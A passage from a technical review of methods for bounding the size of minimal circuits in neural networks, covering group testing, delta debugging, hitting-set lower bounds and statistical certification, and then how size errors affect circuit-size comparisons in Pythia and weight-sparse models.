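The standard rule can fail on ADDER edges even though they are not backups. Suppose ten edges each contribute 0.1 to F and τ is 0.85. Ablating any one edge leaves F at 0.9, which passes, but ablating any two leaves it at 0.8, which fails. The smallest passing circuit therefore needs nine of the ten edges, although none is important alone.

This is a case of threshold group testing. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) defines a test as negative if the group has at most ℓ important items and positive if it has at least u; the result can go either way in between. (This ℓ is a lower threshold, not the earlier guess at d.) In the ten-edge example, ℓ is 1 and u is 2. Real components have unequal effects, so a network would usually have a range between the two thresholds where the result is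 uncertain, and the number of tests rises steeply with the width of that range.

Opposing components can cause the reverse problem by hiding an important component in the same group. If ablating a helpful head lowers F by 0.3 and ablating an opposing head raises it by 0.3, ablating both leaves F at 1. The test is negative, and binary splitting discards the whole group, including the helpful head.

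Group testing with inhibitors is an extreme case of non-monotonicity. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi et al., 2014) studies tests that are positive only if the group contains at least one important item and no inhibitor. If GPT-2 small has 20 important edges and 20 inhibitors, there are about 2^477 ways to choose them, so identifying both kinds takes at least 478 tests, twice the bound without inhibitors.

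The table lists how many tests are enough when the researcher fixes them all in advance. Here d is the number of important items (or an upper limit on it), r is the number of inhibitors, and u is the threshold or the size of the largest set whose members act jointly.

| Variant | A group is positive if it contains | Tests needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, small chance of error | any important item | d log n |
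| Standard, always right | any important item | d² log n |
| Threshold with no uncertain range | at least u important items | d^1.5 log(n/d) if d is known exactly, otherwise d² log d · log(n/d) |
| Complex | every item of at least one of several sets | ((d + u)/u)^u · ((d + u)/d)^d · (d + u) log(n/(d + u)) |
| Inhibitors, small chance of error | an important item and no inhibitor | d log n if r is at most proportional to d, (r²/d) log n if r is much larger |

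Backup components fit the complex variant, since a group is positive only if it includes every member of a backup set. For d = 20 and u = 2 in GPT-2 small, the formula gives well over 100,000 tests, ignoring constant factors, which is more than testing each edge separately. The adaptive search for one pair takes about 30 tests, so when there are backups it is better to choose each test using the results of earlier ones.

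Ganesan and colleagues show that when there are few inhibitors, the number of tests needed grows no faster than in the standard problem. But in their model an inhibitor cancels any number of important items, whereas an opposing head cancels only a limited amount of damage. An opposing head's effect may also depend on the other components, as it does for copy-suppression heads. Bui and colleagues add hybrid items, which act as important items under some conditions and as inhibitors under others. They count more than 7 million versions of the resulting problem and leave the conditions undefined. They propose applying their work to biological neurons, some of which can both excite and inhibit others.

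If every test revealed how many important components the group contained, instead of only a pass or fail, about 2d log₂(n/d)/log₂ d tests would be enough for large d, according to Aldridge and colleagues. For 1,000 important edges in GPT-2 small, this is about 1,000 tests instead of 6,400. However, the measured F is too noisy to count those edges reliably. If they contributed equally to F, each would account for only 0.001, while F has a standard error of 0.011 even with 2,000 prompts. Unequal effects would make counting harder.

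### Delta debugging

Software engineers face a similar problem when a large input crashes a program and they want the smallest part that still does. Zeller and Hildebrandt's 2002 algorithm ddmin, the best-known form of delta debugging, removes chunks of the input for as long as the crash persists. They used it to reduce 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to three. For circuits, the input is the set of components, and the property to preserve is passing the faithfulness test:

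1. Divide the current circuit into two chunks.
2. Test each chunk alone. If one passes, make it the current circuit and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test the circuit without each chunk in turn. If one of these passes, make it the current circuit and repeat from step 2 with one chunk fewer, but at least two.
4. If nothing passes, double the number of chunks, up to one per component, and return to step 2. Stop when every chunk is a single component and no removal passes.

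The final circuit ddmin returns is always locally minimal, even if the test is not monotone, but it is guaranteed to be subset-minimal only if the test is monotone. In the worst case, ddmin takes n² + 3n tests, which is about 1.05 million for 1,024 components. If a single component is sufficient and every circuit containing it passes, ddmin takes at most 2 log₂ n tests, which is 20 for the same number of components.

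On the XOR network, ddmin can find a smaller circuit than bisection but can still miss the smallest one. With the nodes in the order v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆, v₁, bisection returned all six. With the same order, ddmin first tests {v₂, v₃, v₄} and {v₅, v₆, v₁}, and both fail. It then divides the nodes into four chunks, for example {v₂}, {v₃, v₄}, {v₅} and {v₆, v₁}. The chunk {v₃, v₄} passes, but neither of its nodes passes alone, so ddmin returns it after six tests. This circuit is locally minimal, although v₁ alone would have been enough. If the four chunks had been {v₂, v₃}, {v₄, v₅}, {v₆} and {v₁}, ddmin would have returned v₁.

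The algorithm can also get past the dip that caused bisection to end at 701 components on the example curve. It first tests the top 512 components, which fail. Suppose the bottom 512 also fail. It then divides the model into four chunks and tests the top 256 components, which pass, and then the top 128, which also pass. After these four tests, it has a passing circuit of 128 components. It can then remove components from any position, so the final circuit may have fewer than 120.

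Here, ddmin succeeds only because a chunk boundary falls within the first passing stretch. If only sizes 130 to 250 had passed below the dip, ddmin would have missed them at this stage. Noise can also cause errors, because a circuit that wrongly passes becomes the new starting point and the components outside it are never restored. It's therefore best to confirm each reduction on fresh prompts before discarding anything, and to remeasure the final circuit on prompts not used in the search.

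### Grouped ablation in circuit research

Circuit researchers ablate components in groups, often to check a set they have already chosen. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, clusters heads that tend to be active together, ablates a whole cluster and compares the damage with that from ablating matched random groups. Xu measures the damage by the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the target token, and finds the last two more reliable than the loss. Xu concludes that a cluster is only a candidate circuit until joint ablation confirms it. Attention patterns could not replace the ablation, because heads could matter before a clear pattern formed during training, and a head with a sharp pattern could have no function.

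Random controls are necessary because ablating a large group may damage the model regardless of which components it contains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* includes such controls for circuits containing 1.74% to about 13% of a model's edges. Ablating random edges did not cause damage comparable to that caused by ablating the circuit. This is encouraging for group testing, which requires most components to be harmless when ablated together, but it doesn't show that random groups of this size would pass at τ = 0.85.

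*Conditional Co-Ablation* comes closer to using groups as a search method by ranking backup heads after ablating the primary ones. None of these studies uses adaptive splitting to find a circuit, so the test counts for GPT-2 small are calculated from the standard rule, not measured. Before starting a search, a researcher could check that rule by ablating random groups of several sizes and seeing whether the results for each size imply the same number of important components.

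## Certifying an upper and a lower bound

A bracket gives a lower and an upper bound on a circuit's size. One circuit that passes a careful measurement is enough to establish the upper bound. A lower bound of 50 means that every circuit with fewer than 50 components fails, including circuits that no ranking would produce, so establishing it requires either an exhaustive check or a theorem that extends the result of one test to many circuits. For 95% confidence in the whole bracket, a researcher can allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

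### Retesting a passing circuit

A search reports a circuit because it passed the performance test, so the measurement used to select it probably overstates its performance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, note more generally that the setting with the best measured result may rank first because of sampling variation, especially when data are scarce. The remedy is to retest the circuit on prompts that were not used in the ranking or the search.

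The ratio F is awkward to test because its denominator is also an estimate. It is simpler to compute, for each prompt,

d = Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt) − τ(Y(clean) − Y(corrupt)).

The researcher should first check that the intact model scores higher than the corrupted one on average. If it does, the mean of d is at or above zero exactly when F is at or above τ. If the intact model scores lower, a positive mean of d indicates that F is below τ and the circuit fails.

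Suppose the 120-component circuit from the running example has a mean d of 0.06 logits on 1,000 held-out prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With a gap of 4.0 logits between the intact and corrupted models, this corresponds to F = 0.865. The standard error is 0.8/√1,000 ≈ 0.025, so the mean is 2.37 standard errors above zero. If the circuit's true F were exactly 0.85, a mean at least this high would occur about 0.9% of the time. This p-value is below 5%, so the circuit passes a one-sided test at that level.

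The standard deviation of 0.8 is smaller than the 2.0 used earlier for a circuit's raw score because d is a paired difference.

The conclusion changes if the researcher tested ten sizes on the held-out prompts and reported the smallest that passed, because each test gives a failing circuit another chance to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each size needs a p-value below 0.5%, and 0.9% is too high. To have an 80% chance of certifying a circuit whose true mean d is 0.06, a researcher needs about 1,100 prompts for a single test and about 2,080 with the correction.

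A researcher who tests only one circuit size on the held-out prompts needs no correction for multiple comparisons, even if the search tried hundreds of sizes, as long as the search used other prompts.

A circuit can pass on held-out prompts and still contain components that were selected only because of the prompts used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rerun a discovery method on many random subsets of its data and keep only the components that almost every run selects. They prove that these components would stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the data. By their formula, if each run drops each example with probability 0.9 and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs, the guarantee covers any five insertions, deletions or substitutions. On three GPT-2 small tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with equal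 or better accuracy. The certificate covers which components belong to the circuit and doesn't establish how small a circuit can be, but the method can supply a smaller candidate for the upper bound.

### Certifying several sizes at once

Sometimes a researcher does want to test many sizes on the same held-out prompts, for example to find the smallest one that can be certified. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a framework for this. They developed it for tuning the settings of a trained model, such as a confidence cutoff, but circuit size can take the place of the setting:

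1. For every candidate size, take as the null hypothesis that its circuit fails.
2. Compute a p-value for each size from the held-out prompts.
3. Certify sizes by a rule that keeps the chance of even one false certification below δ.

The guarantee covers all the certified sizes together, so the researcher can report the smallest after seeing the results. It holds for any curve shape, even when the p-values depend on one another, as they will when every size uses the same prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues give p-values that are valid at any sample size. Logit differences are unbounded, so their p-values rely on the central limit theorem and are approximate.

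Step 3 can use a Bonferroni correction, but this is stricter than necessary when neighbouring sizes behave alike. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The researcher chooses an order before seeing the held-out results, tests each size at the full level δ, and stops at the first size that can't be certified. Suppose δ is 5% and the circuit with a p-value of 0.9% comes last in a sequence of ten sizes. If the nine before it all have p-values below 5%, fixed-sequence testing certifies it, although Bonferroni would not. If any of the nine fails, testing stops before reaching it.

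For circuits, the natural order is from the full model downwards. On the running example, this sequence certifies sizes 1,024, 1,023 and so on, and stops close to 701. It can't reach the circuits of sizes between 120 and 300, but it certifies every size it passes through, so the last one is an upper bound on the stable crossing.

To reach the smaller circuits, the researcher can start the sequence at several sizes and divide δ between them. With starts at 1,024 and 256, each run gets 2.5%. The second run certifies the 120-component circuit if every size tested from 256 down to 120 has a p-value below 2.5%. Ten starts would leave 0.5% for each, the same as Bonferroni for ten sizes, but each successful start can certify many consecutive sizes, not just one. The earlier search can help the researcher choose good starting sizes, provided it used different prompts.

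Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme that reassigns a size's share of the permitted error to its neighbours once that size is certified. This lets a researcher concentrate on promising sizes without excluding the rest.

All these p-values assume that the number of prompts is fixed in advance. Checking the result after every batch and stopping once it looks good would invalidate them. Farzaneh and Simeone present an adaptive version of the framework that replaces p-values with e-values, which are measures of evidence that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. This can save many prompts when a circuit passes by a wide margin.

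### Conformal risk control and its monotone condition

Conformal risk control is a related method that seems well suited to choosing a circuit size only if the loss on each example never increases as the setting grows, which the original method requires. It picks the smallest setting whose average loss, computed over a sample plus one worst-case loss, is within a target, and it guarantees that the expected loss on a new example is also within that target. For circuits, the requirement means that adding components must never worsen the result on any prompt, which is stricter than requiring a monotone average curve. The single-prompt curves measured by Wu and colleagues badly violate this condition.

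*Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, gives a counterexample in which, without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. Suppose every circuit short of the full model disagrees with the model on 20% of prompts, the target is 15%, and errors at different sizes are independent. With 200 prompts, each failing size has about a 3% chance of appearing to meet the target. Among 1,023 such sizes, some will almost certainly do so, and the method returns the smallest of them, giving an expected disagreement of 20%. With 2,000 prompts, any failing size is so unlikely to appear to pass that the method almost always correctly returns the full model. Real circuits of neighbouring sizes share most of their components, so their errors are correlated and the problem would be less severe.

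Recent work relaxes the condition in two ways. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study a finite list of m settings and losses between 0 and 1. They prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))),

where n is the number of examples, provided that the last setting meets the target. With 1,024 sizes, the excess is at most 0.066 for 1,000 prompts and 0.021 for 10,000. To keep disagreement within 15%, a researcher with 10,000 prompts should therefore aim for 12.9%. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that no analysis of the same selection rule could improve the rate at which this excess shrinks.

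*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, which requires that adding or removing one example barely changes the expected loss of the selected setting. For smooth losses, the paper proves stability when the curve crosses the target steeply and doesn't come close to it at any smaller setting. In the running example, the dip between 301 and 700 wouldn't affect this condition, but a near miss at 60 components would, because removing one prompt might then change the selected size from 120 to 60. This theorem doesn't apply directly to circuit size, because circuit size changes in whole steps.

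*Conformal Risk Control* suggests making the losses monotone before running the method. One way is to replace each prompt's loss at size k with its highest loss at size k or larger. This is safe, but on the running example it would rule out the circuits between 120 and 300 and return a size near or above the stable crossing. Monotonicity is still a standard assumption. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), for example, assumes that a more conservative setting never raises the loss.

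Learn then Test is the better choice for the upper end of a bracket, even when the losses are monotone, because it limits the probability of certifying a failing circuit. Conformal risk control only limits the loss averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, which is a weaker guarantee about the one circuit that a paper reports.

### Ruling out small circuits one by one

Without monotonicity, the only general way to prove a lower bound is to test every smaller circuit. The number of tests grows very quickly with size.

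| Largest size tested | 144 attention heads | 1,024 components | Lower bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,440 | 524,800 | 3 |
| 3 | 497,784 | about 179 million | 4 |

Noise is a smaller obstacle than the number of circuits. To limit the total error to 2.5% over 524,800 tests, each circuit's mean d must be about 5.3 standard errors below zero, compared with 2.0 for a single test. If d has a standard deviation of 2.0 for these tiny circuits, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.2, and any circuit with F below about 0.58 meets the threshold. Most circuits with one or two components should recover far less than that. But the normal approximation is poor this far into the tail, so a circuit with F anywhere near 0.58 needs more prompts.

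The full set of tests takes about 52 million prompt runs and proves only that the smallest passing circuit has at least three components. A useful lower bound requires a way to exclude many circuits with one test.

### Blocking sets and hitting sets

If the test is monotone, one failed ablation can rule out many circuits. Suppose the full model fails when a researcher removes a set of components B. Every circuit that contains nothing from B is a subset of the remaining components, so it must fail too. Any passing circuit therefore contains at least one component from B. Hadad and colleagues call B a blocking set.

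A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Every passing circuit is a hitting set for the blocking sets, so the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit. The bound holds even if the collection of blocking sets is incomplete. If the collection is complete, the smallest hitting set is itself a smallest passing circuit. If this hitting set failed, the components outside it would form a blocking set that it doesn't hit, which is a contradiction.

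Hadad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Remove each single component from the full model and record the removals that make it fail.
2. Find the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. Its size is a lower bound.
3. Test the hitting set as a circuit. If it passes, it is a smallest passing circuit, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, repeat with pairs, then triples and so on, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set.

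Take a model with six components, a to f, whose circuits pass if they contain a, at least one of b and c, and at least two of d, e and f. This test is monotone.

| Round | Removals tested | Blocking sets found | Smallest hitting set | Does it pass? | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 single components | {a} | {a} | no | 1 |
| 2 | 10 pairs without a | {b, c}, {d, e}, {d, f}, {e, f} | {a, b, d, e} | yes | 4 |

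The algorithm proves that the minimum is exactly four components after 16 removals and two tests of hitting sets. Ruling out every circuit of up to three components directly would take 41 tests, and the researcher would still have to find a passing circuit of four.

Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but this step doesn't require running the network, and modern solvers often handle it well. The idea is well established outside interpretability. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper about the assumptions that protocols depend on, traces it to Reiter's theory of diagnosis, where the possible explanations of a fault are the hitting sets of the observed conflicts. Engineers use the same pairing in fault trees, where a cut set is a group of parts whose joint failure brings down the system and a path set is a group whose functioning keeps it running.

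The bound is easiest to see when the blocking sets don't overlap, because a circuit then needs a different component for each. Ten separate backup pairs, for example, give a lower bound of ten. Overlapping sets can give a higher bound than separate ones. In the earlier example of ten edges that each contribute 0.1 to F, with τ = 0.85, no single edge is a blocking set but every pair is. A circuit that leaves out two edges contains neither member of that pair, so the smallest hitting set has nine edges, which is the true minimum circuit size.

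Searching exhaustively for small blocking sets takes as many tests as checking small circuits directly, and a model with 1,024 components has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. But testing every circuit of one or two components can prove a lower bound of at most three, while blocking sets of one or two components could prove a bound in the hundreds if enough of them exist. Proving a bound doesn't require finding all the blocking sets, so a researcher can also find some of them by binary splitting, as in group testing.

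This certification isn't valid unless the test is monotone. On the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full model, so the algorithm records each of these nodes as a blocking set. The smallest hitting set is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which passes. The algorithm would therefore certify that the smallest passing circuit has five nodes, with no sign of an error in its output, even though v₁ alone passes.

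### A test that is monotone by construction

Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the definition of a pass. Their test combines two requirements, both with a tolerance for how far the circuit's output may be from the model's:

- Input robustness requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every input in a continuous region Z, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most 0.01 in any pixel.
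- Patching robustness requires it to stay within the tolerance for every set of values that the removed components could take when the model runs on inputs from a region Z′.

The combined test covers every pair of an input in Z and a patch from Z′, and it passes a circuit only if the worst case is within the tolerance.

If Z′ contains Z, monotonicity holds because adding a component to the circuit cannot make the worst case worse. While the component is outside the circuit, it can take any value it has on inputs from Z′. Once added, it takes its value on the current input, which lies in Z, so that value was already among the possibilities. Adding the component therefore only removes options from the worst case.

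The argument needs a second assumption, which Hadad and colleagues call closure under concatenation. If one component can take a value on one input and another component can take a value on a second input, some single input in Z′ must produce both values. Many networks will not satisfy this. In Hadad and colleagues' network of cancelling nodes, for example, no input changes one node of a +x and −x pair without changing the other.

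Monotonicity then fails. With a single pair, the circuit that leaves out both nodes passes, because their patched values come from the same input and cancel. Adding one node of the pair makes the circuit fail, because that node is now computed from the current input while the other still has a patched value. If the test allowed every mixture of patched values, the smaller circuit would also fail and monotonicity would hold again.

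In the experiments, all patched values for a test come from one input, so monotonicity depends on closure. Hadad and colleagues do not report checking whether their networks satisfy closure. The sizes of their certified circuits are still valid upper bounds under the combined test, since each circuit passed it, but the lower bounds are conditional on closure.

A lower bound for this strict test also doesn't apply to the usual test, which uses average performance. A circuit that fails in the worst case over a region may still reach 0.85 on average, so the smallest circuit that passes the usual test could be smaller than the bound.

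### What verifiers have certified

Hadad and colleagues check a whole region of inputs by joining the model and the circuit into a single network and running α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. They tested four small vision models: the digit network mentioned earlier (MNIST, 34 neurons) and convolutional networks for everyday objects (CIFAR-10, 72 filters), traffic signs (GTSRB, 48 filters) and estimating an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet, 8 filters).

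The experiment used one pass of one-at-a-time removal with two kinds of test. The sampled test used a few images, and the certified test covered the region around them. The table gives the average circuit sizes and the share of circuits that the verifier found robust over the region.

| Model | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
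|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

The certified version reaches 100% by design, because it makes only the removals it can certify. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. On CIFAR-10, more than half failed under tiny changes to the images used to find them, and certification added fewer than three filters on average. The sampled sizes were therefore too small for a circuit meant to work beyond the exact images tested.

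The certified size depends heavily on the region, so the two should be reported together. On MNIST, the average certified size rose from 14.5 neurons when pixels could change by 0.005 to 28.8, most of the network, when they could change by 0.05. The sampled circuits stayed at about 12.6 neurons, and none was robust over the larger region.

Certification against changes in the patched values gave less regular results. On MNIST, circuits found with zero ablation averaged 20.0 neurons and 58% were robust, while certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons. Zero ablation can be disruptive, which may have led the search to keep neurons that are unnecessary under the realistic test. On CIFAR-10, the certified search took about 90 minutes per circuit. That comparison is less reliable because the verifier timed out on 31% of the robustness checks, and Hadad and colleagues excluded those cases.

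The hitting-set experiments covered only MNIST, using 50 single images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 such sets, and each took up to 30 seconds to check, so the checks were split among 14 processes. No circuit found by one-at-a-time removal was smaller than the hitting-set bound. In some runs the two sizes were equal, and some hitting sets passed the combined test. Under the monotonicity assumption, the circuits in both cases are proven minima.

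*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this kind of verification is still confined to small models because the techniques scale poorly to transformers. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) gets further by changing the model. He took a network about the size of GPT-2 small, removed the normalisation layers, replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs, and retrained only those programs' connections. The modified model has a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. An automated solver proved that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds.

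For each edge, the solver also found 640 prompts on which removing that edge changes the answer. The circuit is therefore locally minimal, but Somani explicitly does not claim that it is the smallest in the model. For a similar bracket task, a circuit found in the existing heads matched exactly only when it kept all 144. Sparser circuits came close but made occasional mistakes outside the data used to find them, so requiring exact agreement can make a circuit look far less compact than an average score would.

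### Statistical tests for superfluous edges

An earlier approach uses statistics instead of proof and works on ordinary transformers. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether a published circuit contains edges it doesn't need. To measure how much removing a presumably irrelevant edge changes the score, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges, repeating this up to 10,000 times.

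The minimality test's null hypothesis is that an edge in the circuit matters more than 90% of the random edges do. If the test rejects this hypothesis after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested, it classifies the edge as unnecessary. A circuit passes if the test finds no unnecessary edges, but passing doesn't prove that every edge is necessary. The test also removes edges one at a time, so it can't detect two edges whose effects cancel.

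Two circuits built into synthetic models passed the test, as did two found in very small transformers. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification and for completing year ranges failed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and about 50% from the second with little effect on faithfulness. These results lower the upper bounds on the size of both circuits but provide no lower bound. One of the circuits that passed, for completing Python documentation, still had a few edges that could be removed. The random edges in that case had almost no effect, so an edge with a tiny effect could still count as necessary.

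Shi and colleagues also tested whether circuits perform as well as the model and whether they outperform random ones. None of the four circuits found in trained transformers was statistically equivalent to its model. But the two GPT-2 small circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so a lenient score does not explain their small size.

Two of their other findings bear on the hitting-set method. Faithfulness both rose and fell as they removed edges from the indirect object circuit, and with corrupted-input ablation, removing either GPT-2 small circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. If a test is monotone, removing more components never turns a failure into a pass. Both findings concern scores rather than pass/fail results, so they don't prove that a test at a given τ is not monotone, but they make it unsafe to assume monotonicity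 for average faithfulness in a transformer.

### A bracket for the running example

In the 1,024-component example, the dip from 301 to 700 proves that the test is not monotone, so hitting-set bounds are unavailable. Suppose the researcher has tested every circuit with one or two components and all of them failed. For the first crossing, suppose also that F rises linearly toward 0.85 at 120 components, as in the earlier example, but is slightly above 0.85 at 120 itself. The available bounds are then as follows.

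| Quantity | Lower end | Evidence | Upper end | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest passing circuit | 3 | all 524,800 circuits of one or two components fail | 120 | the top 120 components pass a held-out test, p = 0.9% |
| First crossing | 118 or 119 | a fixed sequence of failures from size 1 upwards | 120 | the same held-out test |
| Stable crossing | about 701 | a size just below 701 fails | about 701 | a fixed sequence of passes from 1,024 downwards |

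The fixed sequence of tests for the first crossing reverses the null hypothesis, so rejecting it shows that a circuit fails. With 1,000 prompts and a 2.5% error rate, F has to be about 0.012 below τ for a test to reject. F rises by about 0.007 per component, so the last one or two sizes before 120 are too close to τ for the tests to show that they fail. The bounds on the stable crossing are equally tight only if F crosses τ steeply near 701.

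The bracket from 3 to 120 is wide because its lower end must hold for every possible circuit, while the bracket for the first crossing applies to only one ranking. Pruning the 120-component circuit and retesting the result on fresh prompts could lower the upper end with modest effort, but raising the lower end from 3 to 4 would take another 178 million tests.

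## What size errors do to interpretability claims

Researchers usually report a circuit size to compare it with another, then conclude that circuits grow with the model or that some kind of training makes a behaviour easier to trace. Errors in either size carry over into the comparison and can make the larger circuit appear smaller.

### From two brackets to a ratio

If one size lies between a₁ and a₂ and another between b₁ and b₂, the ratio of the first to the second lies between a₁/b₂ and a₂/b₁. Bisection on the 1,024-component example returns an upward crossing, so its answer lies in the bracket [120, 701]. Suppose the bracket for a second model is [200, 260]. The first model's circuit could then be anywhere from 0.46 times (120/260) to 3.5 times (701/200) the size of the second's, so a reader can't tell which model has the smaller circuit.

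Measuring the second model's circuit more precisely barely helps. Even if its size were exactly 230, the ratio could still be anything from 0.52 to 3.0. We can tell which circuit is larger only if the first model's bracket narrows until it lies entirely below 200 or entirely above 260.

Using the same crossing for both models removes the ambiguity, but which model is favoured can still depend on whether that crossing is the first or the stable one, as in the earlier comparison.

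The bounds on the smallest passing circuit are too wide to show which of two models needs fewer components. The bracket for the first model was [3, 120]. If the same exhaustive check gives [3, 200] for the second, the ratio of the first size to the second lies between 0.015 and 40. A claim that one model needs fewer components than another is therefore nearly always a claim about the circuits that one search method found in each.

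The error rates add up too, so 95% confidence in the ratio takes 97.5% confidence in each bracket.

### Random errors and shared errors

Many papers average circuit sizes over tasks, which reduces independent errors but not errors shared by every task. Suppose a study compares two models on 20 tasks, and the measured ratio of their circuit sizes on each task is wrong by a factor of 4, up or down with equal probability and independently of the other tasks. The geometric mean of the 20 ratios will usually be within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. If every ratio is instead 4 times too high, the mean will also be 4 times too high, however many tasks the study includes.

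With valid starting ends and no noise, dips can make bisection overestimate the first crossing but never underestimate it, so averaging can't eliminate the error for either model. The overestimates cancel in the ratio only if dips are about equally common and wide in both models. If 30% of tasks had a dip like the running example's in one model and none did in the other, the mean ratio would be too high by a factor of 5.8^0.3, or 1.7.

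Other shared errors come from a study's design. The ranking method may suit one model better than the other, every comparison may use the same control model, or the search cap may grow with model size.

### Circuit size across training and scale

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each of which has 154 public checkpoints. They covered four tasks: indirect object identification, completing a year range, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. At each checkpoint they ranked edges by absolute EAP-IG score and ran their binary search, capped at 5% of the edges, with a threshold of 80%. They used 70 examples for two of the tasks and 200 for the other two.

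Circuit size here is the number of nodes. The average size across checkpoints correlated with model size at 0.72 for indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for year ranges and 0.6 for pronouns. During training, some circuits stayed stable in size and others fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by model or task.

The fluctuations in circuit size between checkpoints are the finding most vulnerable to search error. When a curve has a dip, a tiny change can move the reported size from one crossing to another. In the running example, one extra failing size moved it from 120 to 513. A model's curve shifts a little between checkpoints, so bisection could report large jumps in size even if the circuit hardly changed. Real reorganisation of the circuit would produce similar jumps, and so would sampling error with 70 examples. Tigges and colleagues published no curves of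 faithfulness against size, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

Size errors also affect their measure of how much a circuit's membership changes. This measure is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number in either. If a search returned the top 120 components at one checkpoint and the top 701 of the same ranking at the next, the overlap would be only 0.17, although the ranking had not changed. In their appendix, a version that weights the edges gives a smoother curve over training, as one would expect if some of the apparent turnover came from components near the cutoff, though this doesn't prove that it did.

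The growth in circuit size with scale has a different weakness, which is that failed searches would produce larger "circuits" in larger models. A search that finds no passing circuit returns the 5% cap, which rises with the number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,324 edges in Pythia-70M and 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B, so the cap would be 66 edges in the first and 4,029 in the second. Nobody outside the project can tell how many searches ended at the cap.

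Even if every search was correct, a circuit's node count and its share of the model's nodes can support different claims. Larger Pythia models generally have more attention heads and MLPs (54 in the 70M model, 408 in the 1.4B model and 1,056 in the 2.8B model). If circuits used the same share of these components in every model, their node counts would still correlate with parameter count at about 0.90 over the six models. The reported correlations are no higher than that, so they support the claim that larger models use more components for a task, but not that they use a larger fraction.

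Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a rough check on a different task, copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models and chose the cutoff for each model separately.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Edges kept, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 |
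| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 |

The largest model keeps nearly five times as many edges as the smallest, but as a share of each model's total edges, it keeps less than a tenth as much. The 1B model breaks the trend in edge counts because it has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model. The larger models' circuits match their full models' output less closely, so the table is better evidence of how the choice of unit affects the comparison than of how circuit size changes with scale.

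Six models is also a small sample. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only the correlation for year ranges does. All four correlations are positive, which is some additional evidence, but they are not independent because they come from the same six models.

Tigges and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on circuit size. They argue that the algorithm for indirect object identification stays the same throughout training, based on interventions that measure the percentage of each step that runs through the expected heads. These percentages stayed stable, and using the wrong crossing to estimate circuit size would not have changed them.

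### The sixteenfold difference in weight-sparse models

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a much larger difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. The difference is measured in edges and averaged over 20 small tasks in Python code, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

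The method first trains a mask that keeps or removes each node, where a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to the running sum. It then uses bisection to find the number of nodes at which the circuit's task loss is 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The bisection step matters because the size it found sometimes differed substantially from the size at the end of mask training.

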